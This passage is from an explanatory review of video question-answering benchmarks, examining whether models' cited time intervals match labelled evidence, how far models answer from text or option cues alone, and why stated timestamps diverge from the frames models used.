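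The joint metric, acc@IoU, counts a response as correct if the chosen option is right and the IoU of the stated and labelled intervals exceeds a threshold. The main results average the scores at thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Chen and colleagues tested models from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but they show how half-hour videos affected the intervals those models cited.

| | Accuracy, full video | Accuracy, clue only | Mean IoU | acc@IoU | Clue recovery rate |
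|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90.3 | 92.2 | 35.5 | 29.8 | 97.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2 | 58.3 | 5.62 | 4.38 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 41.3 | 56.2 | 3.58 | 3.31 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 16.8 | 16.8 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 100 |
| Random choice | 14.2 | 14.2 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 100 |

GPT-4o answered half as many questions correctly as people did, but its joint score was only about a seventh of theirs. People's joint score was itself only 29.8%. One likely reason is that annotators drew an interval around several short moments of evidence instead of timing each one separately, and a second person can easily draw that interval differently.

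CG-Bench's published totals do not show whether right answers tended to come with right intervals. CG-Bench also reports a recall rate for the intervals at the same thresholds, 51.2% for people. If that were the share of questions with a good enough interval, at least 41.5% of the questions would have had both a right answer and a right interval, but the reported figure is 29.8%. The recall rate must therefore count something other than questions, or come from a different set of questions.

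The paper's introduction reports what sounds like a steeper fall, "from 53.9 to 21.7", under its credibility and open-ended evaluations. The first number is GPT-4o's multiple-choice accuracy in a frame-sampling experiment on a subset of 1,000 questions. The second is given without a metric and is not in any of the results tables. It is most likely acc@IoU with a threshold of zero, the setting that Chen and colleagues used for such experiments. GPT-4o scored between 20.4% and 26.7% on that measure when it received the frames' timestamps, whereas its open-ended accuracy was well above 30%.

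If the 21.7% was measured at a threshold of zero, it is generous, because any overlap counts and a model that cited the whole video would pass every time. On the full benchmark, with the stricter thresholds, the figure falls from 45.2% to 4.38%.

GPT-4o cited some of the wrong times because it didn't know when each frame occurred. When the researchers added the time of each frame to the prompt, its zero-threshold acc@IoU rose from 10.7% to 20.4%, while its accuracy stayed about the same (51.8% and 51.6%). A model may therefore use the right frames to answer a question and still cite the wrong seconds.

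CG-Bench's other measure of credibility does not ask for a citation. The clue recovery rate (CRR) compares accuracy on the full video with accuracy when the model receives only the labelled evidence:

$$\text{CRR} = \frac{\min(\text{accuracy}_{\text{full}},\ \text{accuracy}_{\text{clue}})}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{clue}}} \times 100\%$$

GPT-4o's CRR is its accuracy on the full video (45.2) divided by its accuracy on the clue alone (58.3), or 77.5%. A model that can find the evidence among half an hour of other material should do at least as well with the full video as with the clue. But a model that ignores the video also does no worse when the video gets longer, so random choice and the text-only run both score 100. A high CRR is informative only if accuracy on the clue is well above what the model scores without the video.

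A low CRR may only partly reflect failed search, because much of the evidence was missing from the frames sampled from the full video. The models received 32 frames of the clue, or slightly more than one per second, but typically 128 frames of the full video, about one every 13 seconds. On a sample of 296 questions, people who saw only 128 frames of the full video answered 59.9% correctly, compared with 90.3% for people who watched all of it.

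### Evidence that needs a description

Each item of evidence in EG-VQA consists of a time interval and a short description of what happens in it. The benchmark has 11,838 open-ended questions about 2,067 videos, which average three minutes. GPT-4o wrote the questions, answers and evidence from existing timed descriptions of the videos. Two other models screened the results, and human annotators settled the disagreements. In an audit of 1,000 questions, annotators removed 4.4% as invalid.

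Open-ended questions are hard to answer by guessing. Without the video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's relaxed accuracy, which gives half credit for partly correct answers, fell from 27.96% to 4.36%. Answering from the question alone therefore can't be the main reason for wrong citations on EG-VQA.

To score evidence, Huang and colleagues pair each predicted item with at most one reference item. A pair counts as a match if the IoU of the two intervals is at least $\alpha$ and the similarity of the two descriptions, which a sentence-embedding model computes, is at least $\beta$. With $M$ matches among $n_p$ predicted and $n_g$ reference items, precision is $M/n_p$, recall is $M/n_g$, and

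$$\text{EG-F1} = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2M}{n_p+n_g}$$

If the reference has two items and the model gives three, one of which matches, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. The main reported score is the average over three settings of $(\alpha, \beta)$: (0.3, 0.5), (0.3, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.75).

GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, gave the best answers of the models tested, with a relaxed accuracy of 45.95%, compared with 70.95% for three human annotators who each answered the same 200 test questions. Its average EG-F1 was 10.56, compared with 56.34 for the annotators. A breakdown by requirement shows that most of this shortfall comes from the text rather than from locating evidence.

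| What a match requires | GPT-5.6 Luna | EG-Reasoner | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU ≥ 0.3 | 41.88 | 48.02 | 89.48 |
| IoU ≥ 0.3, text similarity ≥ 0.5 | 25.60 | 28.79 | 84.61 |
| IoU ≥ 0.3, text similarity ≥ 0.75 | 4.09 | 4.95 | 47.67 |
| IoU ≥ 0.5 | 22.39 | 27.27 | 68.75 |
| IoU ≥ 0.5, text similarity ≥ 0.75 | 1.99 | 3.12 | 36.74 |

When only timing is scored, at the looser threshold, GPT-5.6 Luna scores a little under half as high as people do. When the descriptions must also match closely, it scores less than a tenth as high. That requirement also cuts people's scores by nearly half, although they presumably understood the events they were describing. The reference descriptions are terse, such as "Roll the lemons", so a fuller description of the same event may well fall below the similarity threshold. A low EG-F1 can therefore result from a wrong time, a wrong event or different wording.

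The benchmark's joint score brings in the answer. With $a_i$ the credit for answer $i$ (0, 0.5 or 1) and $s_i$ a soft version of EG-F1 without thresholds,

$$\text{joint score} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i s_i$$

In the soft version, each pair contributes its IoU multiplied by its text similarity. An item with an IoU of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.6 earns 0.3, even though a reviewer might find it usable. GPT-5.6 Luna's joint score is 6.81 and people's is 33.81, but neither score is the percentage of answers that were grounded. Dividing the joint score by relaxed accuracy gives the average quality of the evidence behind the answers that earned credit, on a scale from 0 to 1. This average is 0.15 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.17 for EG-Reasoner and 0.48 for people.

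### Events shorter than a second

Timing events is even harder on Moment-Video, the benchmark of brief events. For the 300 questions with timed events, Liu and colleagues asked three open models to give the start and end of every event that supports the answer. They counted a predicted interval as a match if its IoU with an annotated one was at least 0.5. They then checked whether each model had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier run, so the times and answers came from separate responses.

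| Model | Mean localisation F1 | Accuracy where all events matched | Accuracy on other questions | Correct answers with all events matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.60 | 40.0 (12 of 30) | 24.4 (66 of 270) | 15.4 (12 of 78) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10.99 | 44.4 (12 of 27) | 30.0 (82 of 273) | 12.8 (12 of 94) |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 3.68 | 33.3 (4 of 12) | 20.5 (59 of 288) | 6.3 (4 of 63) |

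All three models were more accurate, by 12.8 to 15.6 percentage points, on questions where they had found all the events. That gap is larger than the three points for FrozenBiLM or GroundFormer on NExT-GQA. But each model found all the events for only 12 to 30 questions. If Qwen3.6-27B had answered two fewer of its 27 correctly, its gap would have halved. Half of the 300 questions depend on two or more events, which makes them harder to match completely. They may also be harder to answer, which would produce a gap even if the models never used the moments they located.

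Missing frames don't explain the low localisation scores. The models received up to 128 frames per video, at up to eight per second, and about 97% of the annotated intervals contained at least one of these frames. A frame inside the interval may not show the event clearly, so two annotators also checked the frames. For these three models, they judged the frames sufficient to answer 278 to 291 of the 300 questions. The models answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of those questions correctly.

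The matching rule explains more of the gap, because the median event lasts only 0.54 seconds. Even a prediction of the right length fails the IoU threshold if it starts more than 0.18 seconds early or late, which is a third of the event's length. For an average NExT-GQA label, the same rule would allow an error of more than two seconds. A model that rounds its times to whole seconds will therefore often fail on Moment-Video even when it has detected the event, although a reviewer who watched the cited second would see the evidence they needed.

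There is some evidence that the models use events they cannot time. When Liu and colleagues removed the frames of the annotated events, accuracy on the 300 questions fell from 30.67% to 15.67% for Qwen3.6-27B, from 25.33% to 14.67% for Gemma-4-31B and from 20.67% to 13.00% for InternVL3.5-30B-A3B. They report no control that removed as many frames from elsewhere, so some of the loss may come from the gaps in the video. Still, Qwen3.6-27B lost about half of its accuracy although it had located all the events on only 9% of the questions, so a wrong interval from this model is weak evidence that it answered without seeing the event.

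### How far the gap has narrowed

EG-Reasoner has a joint score of 23.3 on NExT-GQA, GPT-4o has 4.38 on CG-Bench, and GPT-5.6 Luna has 6.81 on EG-VQA. These scores cannot be compared directly because the benchmarks would score the same citation differently. In the earlier example of a 40-second video with a label from second 12 to second 19, a model that answers correctly and cites seconds 14 to 16 would get an IoP of 1.0 but an IoU of 0.29.

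| Rule | Credit for this response |
|---|---|
| NExT-GQA: IoP of at least 0.5 | 1 |
| CG-Bench: IoU above 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, averaged | 0.4 |
| CG-Bench: IoU above 0 | 1 |
| EG-VQA: IoU of at least 0.3 or 0.5, with matching text | 0 |
| Moment-Video: IoU of at least 0.5 | 0 |

Dividing each model's score by the human score on the same benchmark does not make results comparable across benchmarks. The scoring rules penalize different faults, so a model that cites short, well-placed intervals would score close to humans on one benchmark and far below them on another. Label length also affects scores, because a random guess has a fair chance of landing on the evidence in NExT-GQA and almost none in CG-Bench.

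Progress is therefore visible only where the metric stays the same. On NExT-GQA, the 2023 models gave a passing segment for 20% to 26% of their correct answers. EG-Reasoner did so for 30%, GroundFormer for 35%, and people for 88%. Most of the gap between models and people remains, at least for these systems. The models in this comparison that state their times are also mostly small, with about 7 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the largest commercial models would do.

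On EG-VQA, the commercial models GPT-4o (2024) and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna have almost the same relaxed accuracy, 45.24% and 45.95%. But GPT-5.6 Luna scores about twice as high as GPT-4o on the timing of its citations alone, 32.79 against 15.58, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7. People score 73.76 on the same measure.

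## How a correct answer arises without the labelled moment

Sometimes the model uses the labelled moment but cites the wrong time, which explains many of GPT-4o's wrong citations on CG-Bench when it had no timestamps. In other cases, it may infer the answer from the question and options, from how such events usually go, or from frames elsewhere in the video that show the same thing. Researchers have sometimes interpreted their experiments as if answers from those other frames did not come from the video.

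### The question and options alone

*Can I Trust Your Answer?* tests how many questions can be answered from the text alone by training text-only versions of two of its models, a setup it calls BlindQA. The text-only version of Temp[CLIP] answered 50.3% of the NExT-GQA test questions correctly, compared with 59.4% for the version with video. For FrozenBiLM, the figures were 56.7% and 69.1%. Guessing scores 20%.

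A model's blind score, measured without the video, includes some lucky guesses. If the model can answer a share $k$ of the questions from the text and picks at random among the five options on the rest, it scores $k + 0.2(1-k)$ on average. By this formula, the text was enough to answer about 38% of the questions for Temp[CLIP] and 46% for FrozenBiLM. The formula is a simplification, since models can also rule out an option or two before guessing, but the text clearly accounts for many of the correct answers.

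BlindQA measures what a model can do with the text. The models with video may have answered the same questions by watching. The researchers therefore also compared predictions, and found that the blind models agreed with the video models on 62.5% of the questions. They shared 66% of the video models' correct answers and 79% of their wrong ones. (The overall figure can be the lowest of the three only if the 79% includes questions on which the two chose different wrong options.)

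Most of the 66% would be expected by chance. A blind model that is right on 50% to 57% of all questions would be right on the same share of the questions the video model got right, even if the two models' correct answers were unrelated. Some of the remaining 9 to 16 points may come from questions that are easy both with and without the video.

In the earlier example of the boy with a present, the video models leaned towards "unwrap", and they leaned towards "tear" when another question mentioned paper. If the boy does unwrap the present, the model gets full credit for the answer, though the segment that goes with it may have no connection to how the model chose.

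### Blind runs with newer models

Newer models do at least as well without the video. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, mostly with samples of 300 questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answered from the question and options alone, with instructions to guess the most likely answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash also answered with one frame and with 32 frames. The table gives accuracy in percent for NExT-QA and two benchmarks from the previous section.

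| | Chance | Blind | One frame | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20 | 59.0 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
| ReXTime | 25 | 84.3 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| CG-Bench | 14.6 | 47.5 | 51.7 | 56.7 |

The blind score on NExT-QA is slightly higher than the one FrozenBiLM's text-only version reached after training for the task. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because NExT-QA includes descriptive questions that NExT-GQA leaves out. The questions may also have been in the newer models' training data. Song and colleagues found 44.3% of their NExT-QA questions word for word in Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. They note that a match doesn't show that the answer was there too.

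Without seeing the video, a reader can answer more than 80% of ReXTime questions correctly. VideoChat-R1.5, which led the previous section's comparison with 65.7% on this benchmark, could therefore have reached that score from the text alone. That would help explain its joint score of 6.3%.

The CG-Bench result comes from only 120 questions, and the nine-point difference between the blind run and the 32-frame run could be chance (p = 0.10). The result is also weak evidence about what a model could learn from the whole video, because 32 frames of a half-hour video are about 50 seconds apart. The labelled clues last 23 seconds on average, so most would fall between frames.

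Two years earlier, GPT-4o scored only 16.8% on CG-Bench without video, close to chance. Newer models know more, but GPT-4o's score may also have been low because models without video sometimes decline to answer. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) describes what looks like such a case. In the original results for the benchmark VideoMME, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored less than 15% without video, but a new text-only run of the same model scored 41.4%. VideoMME questions have four options, so a model that always guessed would score about 25%. A score below 15% suggests that the model often picked no option. A low score without video is therefore reassuring only if the model was guessing rather than declining to answer.

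The same paper reports that, without video, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 49.6% on VideoMME and GPT-5 scores 57.1% on the benchmark MMVU. Its conclusion that text alone is enough to answer half the questions doesn't account for lucky guesses. With four options, a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score 50%.

Accuracy without video varies widely between benchmarks. In *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), six of twelve models scored higher with no frames than with their best setting from 8 to 128 frames. Gemma-3-27B-IT reached 84.8% without video and gained only 0.3 points with it. MiniCPM-V-2.6, the weakest model without video, scored 53.2% and gained 6.7 points. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), by contrast, Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% without video on 1,017 four-option questions, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. These questions concern details of one person's own recordings,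 such as where an object was, so general knowledge doesn't help. A stronger model might still find cues that an 8-billion-parameter model misses.

Answer options make it easier for a model to answer correctly without the video. When Liu and colleagues ran six models on Moment-Video without the video, accuracy fell by 9.4 to 20.9 percentage points. These models answered between 1.3% and 11.0% of the open-ended questions correctly, and they did better on multiple-choice questions.

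### What the wrong options give away

NExT-QA's wrong options are taken from similar questions and sometimes mention things that never appear in the video. If one option says that a dog knocked the baby over and the video has no dog, a model can rule it out from nearly any frame. Ruling out all four wrong options this way leaves the right answer, even if the model never sees the fall. A blind run will not reveal this because the model is still using the video, though crudely.

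A model can sometimes pick the correct answer from the options alone. Song and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the options without the question or the video, and it scored significantly above chance on 78 of the 115 benchmarks, in one case by 63 points. On 17 benchmarks, either this options-only run or always choosing the most common answer position came within five points of the accuracy with video.

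A separate bias is a preference for certain positions in the list of options. *Addressing Blind Guessing* compares three models (Video-LLaMA, Video-LLaVA and SeViLA) on four datasets under eleven modifications. Some of these deliberately make the task impossible by using black frames, an empty question, empty options or five identical options. Since no option is then better supported than another, an unbiased model should choose each equally often. Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA strongly favoured the second option and rarely chose those after the third. On NExT-QA, where SeViLA was the most accurate of the three (63.8%), it chose each option about 20% of the time in most of these conditions.

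The paper also finds that the models chose the answer positions in much the same proportions when they received only the labelled frames, rephrased questions or shuffled options, and infers that they rely more on position than on content. This finding doesn't support the inference, because a model that got every answer right would also choose each position about equally often in all these runs. And when the researchers moved the right answer to a position that a model tended not to choose, the model chose that position more often, so content also influenced its choices.

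A bias toward the second option can't explain high accuracy, because always choosing that option scores only 20% when the right answers are spread evenly over the positions. The bias does explain why some answers are unstable. Song and colleagues put the options in eight different orders for Qwen3-VL-8B, a more recent model. On the median benchmark, its accuracy varied by only about five points, but its chosen answer changed on 37% of the questions. When such an answer is right, it is right partly by chance, because of the order of the options, even if the segment given with it looks good.

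### How events usually go

In an ordinary video, the expected event is usually the one that happened, so accuracy can't show whether a model observed the event or only expected it. A baby on the grass probably fell, and someone who chops vegetables will probably cook them. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) separates observation from expectation using cooking videos with a known sequence of steps. The model had to say which action came first, which came last, or in what order the steps occurred. It was shown the video with its steps rearranged, a black video, or an unrelated one. The correct answer for the rearranged video follows the new order, and for the other two it is that the video is blank or doesn't show the action.

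The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three of the six models. The last column shows the share of errors in which the model chose the answer that fits the usual procedure.

| | Rearranged | Black | Unrelated | Errors that follow the usual procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94.9 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 9.3 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5 | 56.8 | 27.8 | 56.3 |
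| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 69.7 |

For each of the six models, between 56% and 70% of errors followed the usual procedure. Because these are shares of errors, they don't measure how often the models answered from expectation across all questions. Some random errors would also follow the usual procedure, so the baseline for comparison is above zero. The human figure of 2.6% is less certain than the model figures because people made errors on at most about 5% of the questions in each condition.

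Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always named a cooking step when shown a black video, yet it correctly answered 69.1% of the questions about rearranged videos, for which the usual order of steps is wrong. If the three conditions had equally many questions, about 60% of its errors came from black videos. So a model can readily make up an answer when the video is black and still read the order of steps from a video that shows them. This is a good reason not to conclude from a high blind score that a model ignores the video when it has one.

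The results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B are less encouraging. It was about as inaccurate with the rearranged video as with the black one, and most of its wrong answers matched the recipe.

In a separate test, Sethuraman and colleagues cut an important action out of a video and presented the rest as complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the sequence that was actually visible in 70% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 82% for people. It also summarised the video in its own words, and another language model failed any summary that included content the remaining video did not show. Only 38% of Gemini's summaries passed, compared with 78% for people. A model that reports the missing action cannot have got it from that video, so there is no segment it could correctly cite.

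### Other frames that also show the answer

Researchers knew before NExT-GQA that models can do fairly well on video tasks from a single frame. Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022) had studied this in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, as had Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*. Drawing on this work, the NExT-GQA researchers added one frame to their text-only model. Its predictions then overlapped more with those of the full video models, although the frame often lay outside the labelled moment.

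In the Video-Index audit, a current model given one frame reached 75.3% accuracy on NExT-QA, compared with a blind score of 59.0% without the video. One frame therefore provided about two thirds of the gain from 32 frames, though this is approximate because the blind score may come from a different model. One frame can show a lawn, a crying baby and the absence of a dog, although it can't show a fall or the order of two actions. Claude Opus 5 reached 78.3% with no images, using only captions that a small model had written for each of the 32 frames without seeing the question.

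*Can I Trust Your Answer?* has the most direct experiment on the labelled moment. The researchers trained models on whole videos, then tested them with frames only from inside the labelled segment (PosQA) or only from outside it (NegQA). Accuracy is in percent.

| | No video (BlindQA) | Only outside the label (NegQA) | Only inside the label (PosQA) | Whole video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temp[CLIP] | 50.3 | 59.1 | 59.8 | 59.4 |
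| FrozenBiLM | 56.7 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 69.1 |

Removing the labelled segment lowered Temp[CLIP]'s score by 0.3 points and FrozenBiLM's by 0.9. With frames from outside the segment, FrozenBiLM kept 11.5 of the 12.4 points it had gained over its text-only version, and Temp[CLIP] kept 8.8 of its 9.1, so nearly everything these models got from the video was also available outside the labelled segment. The researchers take these runs as further support for their belief that the predictions are often not visually grounded, but the gains over the text-only versions show that both models were still using the video.

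Even without the seconds that show the fall, the video in the opening example shows the baby upright on the grass and then on the ground in tears. Most people would infer from this that the baby fell. A model that made the same inference and cited the baby on the ground would fail the overlap test, even though its citation would be faithful.

So the NegQA result is evidence against dependence on the labelled moment, but not against use of the video. Testing whether the video matters at all requires removing all of it. Even then, the comparison here is imperfect because the researchers trained the text-only models separately. With only text to learn from, those models were likely to learn the best textual cues, which a model with video might not have used.

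Individual answers can also change while accuracy stays stable. If removing the labelled frames turned 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 4.1% from wrong to right, FrozenBiLM's accuracy would fall by the same 0.9 points. We can't tell from the totals how many answers changed. The paper cites both models' higher accuracy with PosQA than with NegQA as a sign that grounding helps, but for the same reason, this is weak evidence. The differences of 0.7 and 0.3 points amount to about 39 and 17 questions out of 5,553.

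The researchers suggest that the models' image features are too coarse to tell one frame of a video from another. That would explain why frames from the labelled moment gave no real advantage, but the reason could also be that in some home videos the scene hardly changes. The two explanations are hard to separate with this experiment.

Ok and Lee (2025), in *TempCore*, approached the question with eight newer models of up to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the frames of each video by how well they matched the question and its correct answer, using an image-text encoder. Each model then answered once with the 32 best-matching frames and once with the 32 worst. For question $i$, with $c^{+}_{m,i}$ and $c^{-}_{m,i}$ equal to 1 if model $m$ was right with the best and worst frames and 0 if it was wrong, the sensitivity to frame choice is

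$$\text{FSS}_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{m=1}^{8}\left(c^{+}_{m,i} - c^{-}_{m,i}\right)$$

They counted a question as sensitive if this value was above 0.15 or below −0.15, which requires a net change in at least two of the eight models. They also ran every model with a plain grey image. For 37.0% of the NExT-QA questions, at least half of the models answered correctly with the grey image. By this criterion, another 55.7% needed the video but were not sensitive to the choice of frames. Only 7.3% needed the video and were sensitive, and for about a fifth of those, the best-matching frames lowered accuracy.

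The comparison is weaker for short videos because the two selections overlap. To avoid picking 32 near-identical frames, Ok and Lee took them from different seconds as far as possible. In a 40-second video, the worst-matching frames therefore come from 32 of the 40 seconds, and so do the best-matching ones. The two selections share at least 24 seconds, which may well include the labelled moment. Ok and Lee note that in short clips most selections of 32 frames already contain the relevant content. The 55.7% therefore does not estimate how many questions a model can answer without the labelled moment. NegQA is the better test because it leaves that moment out.

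### Questions that depend on the labelled moment

Questions that a model can answer in several ways dominate the average over all questions. NExT-GQA therefore also reports accuracy on GDQA, a subset of questions that need both the video and temporal grounding. Accuracy there fell to 23.0% for Temp[CLIP], barely above chance, and to 42.6% for FrozenBiLM. On questions that need the video but not necessarily temporal grounding, the two models scored 35.7% and 47.6%.

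If the researchers chose these subsets by removing questions that models could answer blind or from the wrong frames, part of the fall in accuracy comes from removing many of the easy questions. The accuracy on GDQA then shows how little of the models' performance remains without those other ways of answering. It doesn't show that the models are especially weak on such questions.

On GDQA, Temp[CLIP] gave a correct answer with a passing segment for 10.8% of the questions. That is 47% of its correct answers, compared with 26% on the whole test set. For FrozenBiLM, the share rose from 23% to 35%. On the questions that only need the video, the shares were 27% and 24%, almost the same as on the whole set. Removing the questions that need no video therefore did little to improve the match between answers and segments, whereas requiring grounding improved it a lot. This suggests that, for these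 two models, correct answers with failed segments depend at least as much on other frames as on the text.

It also qualifies the earlier finding that answers and segments are nearly independent. The share of segments that pass on GDQA was not published, but mean IoP is a good substitute because the two differ by less than a percentage point for these models on the whole test set. With that substitution, Temp[CLIP] answered about 39% of the GDQA questions correctly when its segment passed and 17% when it failed. FrozenBiLM's figures were about 60% and 37%. On the whole test set, the gaps were 0.3 points for Temp[CLIP] and 3 points for FrozenBiLM. Differences in label length may again contribute, but the attention peaks do seem to carry information about the answer when it depends on a particular moment. Even then, more than half of each model's correct answers came with a segment that failed.

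## Why a reported segment may misrepresent the frames a model used

When a model answers correctly but reports a segment that doesn't match the label, it may have got the answer elsewhere, or it may have used the labelled moment and reported the times badly. The answer and the times are separate outputs, and a model can be much better at one than the other. The label may also be too narrow, or cover only one of several moments that show the answer. Sometimes a segment matches the label even though the model never saw the event.

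Most experiments on stated times use a simpler task, video temporal grounding. The query describes an event, such as a person turning on a light, and the model only has to give the event's start and end times. A common benchmark, Charades-STA, has 3,720 test queries about indoor videos. The videos average 30.6 seconds and the labelled events 7.8 seconds. The usual score is R@0.5, the share of queries for which the predicted interval has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the labelled one. These experiments show how reliable stated times are, but they can't show what a model based an answer on, because the task doesn't include answering a question.

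### Recognising an event and stating its time

In *Your VLM Already Knows When*, Huang, Devereux and Wang (2026) used two methods to get the times of events from four models. In the direct version, the model received the query, the video's length and 16 frames, and wrote a start and an end time. In the scan, the model received short clips one at a time and answered yes or no to whether each showed the event. Software then ranked the clips by the probability of "yes", looked more closely around the three best, and placed an 8-second window around the highest-scoring point. The table shows R@0.5 in percent.

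| Model | Direct | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.4 | 56.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 3.8 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 0.1 | 47.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 2.3 | 39.7 |

Some direct scores are low for reasons mostly unrelated to recognising events. InternVL2-8B tended to cite the whole video, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B failed to write two usable times for 69% of the queries.

The researchers conclude that the main limit is how the model is asked, not what it perceives. The gains in the table overstate the support for this conclusion. Eight seconds is the average event length in the training data, and the directly asked model did not have that information. The scan also covers 36 clips of several frames each, while the direct version uses 16 frames. A good part of the scan's score can also be achieved without watching the video. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports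 that always citing the first ten seconds scores 31.7% on the same test set.

Another figure from the scan avoids these problems because it involves no window. In a probe of 3,600 clips, 27.9% lay inside the labelled event, but the highest-ranked clip of a video did so 66.0% of the time. The model's yes-or-no answers were much less useful, since it answered "no" for about three quarters of the clips that showed the event. So the model had information about when the event happened that did not appear in those answers or in its stated times.

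The score for stated times also depends heavily on the set-up. The same Qwen2.5-VL-7B weights score 28.4% in the direct version above and 48.0% in Jin and colleagues' set-up, which samples two frames per second. Huang, Devereux and Wang cite a result of 53.6% for those weights with the model's own way of encoding time.

### How models write times and receive them

Many models write times as ordinary text, one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. *How Should Video LLMs Output Time?* (2026) gives the training loss for this approach. If $w_1, \dots, w_L$ are the tokens of a correct response such as "from 52.0 to 63.0 seconds", and $x$ is the video with the query, the loss is

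$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(w_j \mid w_{<j}, x)$$

The training loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to each correct token. If the correct time is 52 seconds, a model that leans towards "53" therefore gets the same loss as one that leans equally strongly towards "92", although the first is off by one second and the second by forty. Video training sets also often neglect timing, and mostly teach captioning, summarising and reasoning (*DisTime*, 2025).

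A model also needs the time of each frame. *TimeLens* (2025) compares ways of supplying it by training versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same data. The table gives R@0.5 in percent on relabelled versions of three benchmarks.

| What the model receives | Charades | ActivityNet | QVHighlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, as text before each frame | 53.9 | 46.3 | 62.2 |
| Frame number, as text before each frame | 51.6 | 39.1 | 52.1 |
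| Seconds, drawn onto each frame | 50.7 | 42.2 | 58.3 |
| Frame number, drawn onto each frame | 48.0 | 34.0 | 43.6 |
| One list of all the times in the prompt | 49.4 | 35.5 | 45.8 |

On QVHighlights, the best and worst methods are almost 19 points apart. Frame numbers do worse than seconds in every comparison, probably because the model has to convert them using a frame spacing that varies between videos.

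Another method ties the position numbers of a model's input tokens to the time of each frame. Qwen2.5-VL used this method, but its developers replaced it with written times in Qwen3-VL. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that the position numbers became very large and sparse in long videos, and that learning them required training data sampled at many different frame rates. *TimeLens* reports much lower scores for this method too, but they are identical to its scores for Time-R1-7B, a separately trained model, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

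Written times help in only some set-ups. *VidToC* (2026) finds that they improve the grounding of a Qwen2.5 model on Charades without further training. When Huang, Devereux and Wang added them to their direct prompt for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 66.8% of the responses still contained a usable interval. When they asked the model to reason before giving the times, it gave no usable interval in any of the 400 test cases. The extra text may have disrupted the response format even where it supplied useful information.

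For VideoQA, the clearest evidence is still the CG-Bench experiment, in which frame times greatly improved GPT-4o's intervals but not its answers.

### Attention while reading and while writing

A model sometimes attends to the right frames and then writes the wrong time. In *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking*, Du, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested which attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention, grounding depends on. They blocked each head's attention from the query to the video and measured how far the mean IoU fell. Only a few heads had a large effect. While the model read the query, the top five heads gave the labelled interval more attention than chance would predict. While it wrote the times, attention sometimes drifted to a conspicuous but irrelevant part of the video, and the model gave times that matched that part. *CAVE* (2026) calls a similar mismatch "evidence–timestamp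 misalignment" and trains a model to reduce it.

This drift seems to explain some wrong times, but probably not most of them. If it caused most of them, intervals read off the earlier attention should be better than the stated ones. On QVHighlights, however, the attention intervals have a mean IoU of 51.7%, while the stated intervals of the three models in the study range from 51.8% to 63.3%. Du and colleagues also cropped the video to the high-attention interval in uncertain cases and asked again, which raised the mean IoU by at most 3.5 points.

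It is unclear whether a model's confidence helps identify bad segments. Huang, Devereux and Wang examined three models trained for grounding (TimeChat, LITA and VTG-LLM) and found that 77% to 80% of the wrong predictions were confident. Du and colleagues tested the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B and found that intervals the models generated with higher probability overlapped the labels better. Confidence may have become more informative in newer models, but the two studies also measured it differently.

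Models can also contradict the times they have stated. *Understanding Temporal Logic Consistency in Video-Language Models through Cross-Modal Attention Discriminability* (2025) reports that they often do so when questions are rephrased, partly because of attention heads that barely distinguish frames from different times. A stated time can therefore be an unstable record of what the model detected, though a contradiction doesn't show which response is wrong.

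### Where people disagree about the evidence

Even a perfect report of the frames a model used could fail to match the label, because people don't always agree on the evidence. In the human study in *Can I Trust Your Answer?*, participants' segments had a mean IoP of 72.1%, so on average 28% of a marked segment lay outside the label. The mean IoU was 61.2%, about what two segments of 6.7 seconds (the average length of a label) would have if one started 1.6 seconds after the other.

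Some of the disagreement is about more than where an event begins and ends. For 8.3% of the questions, less than 30% of the participant's segment lay inside the label. Some of these participants may have misunderstood the question, but others had probably found different evidence, because people usually answered correctly even when their segment missed the label.

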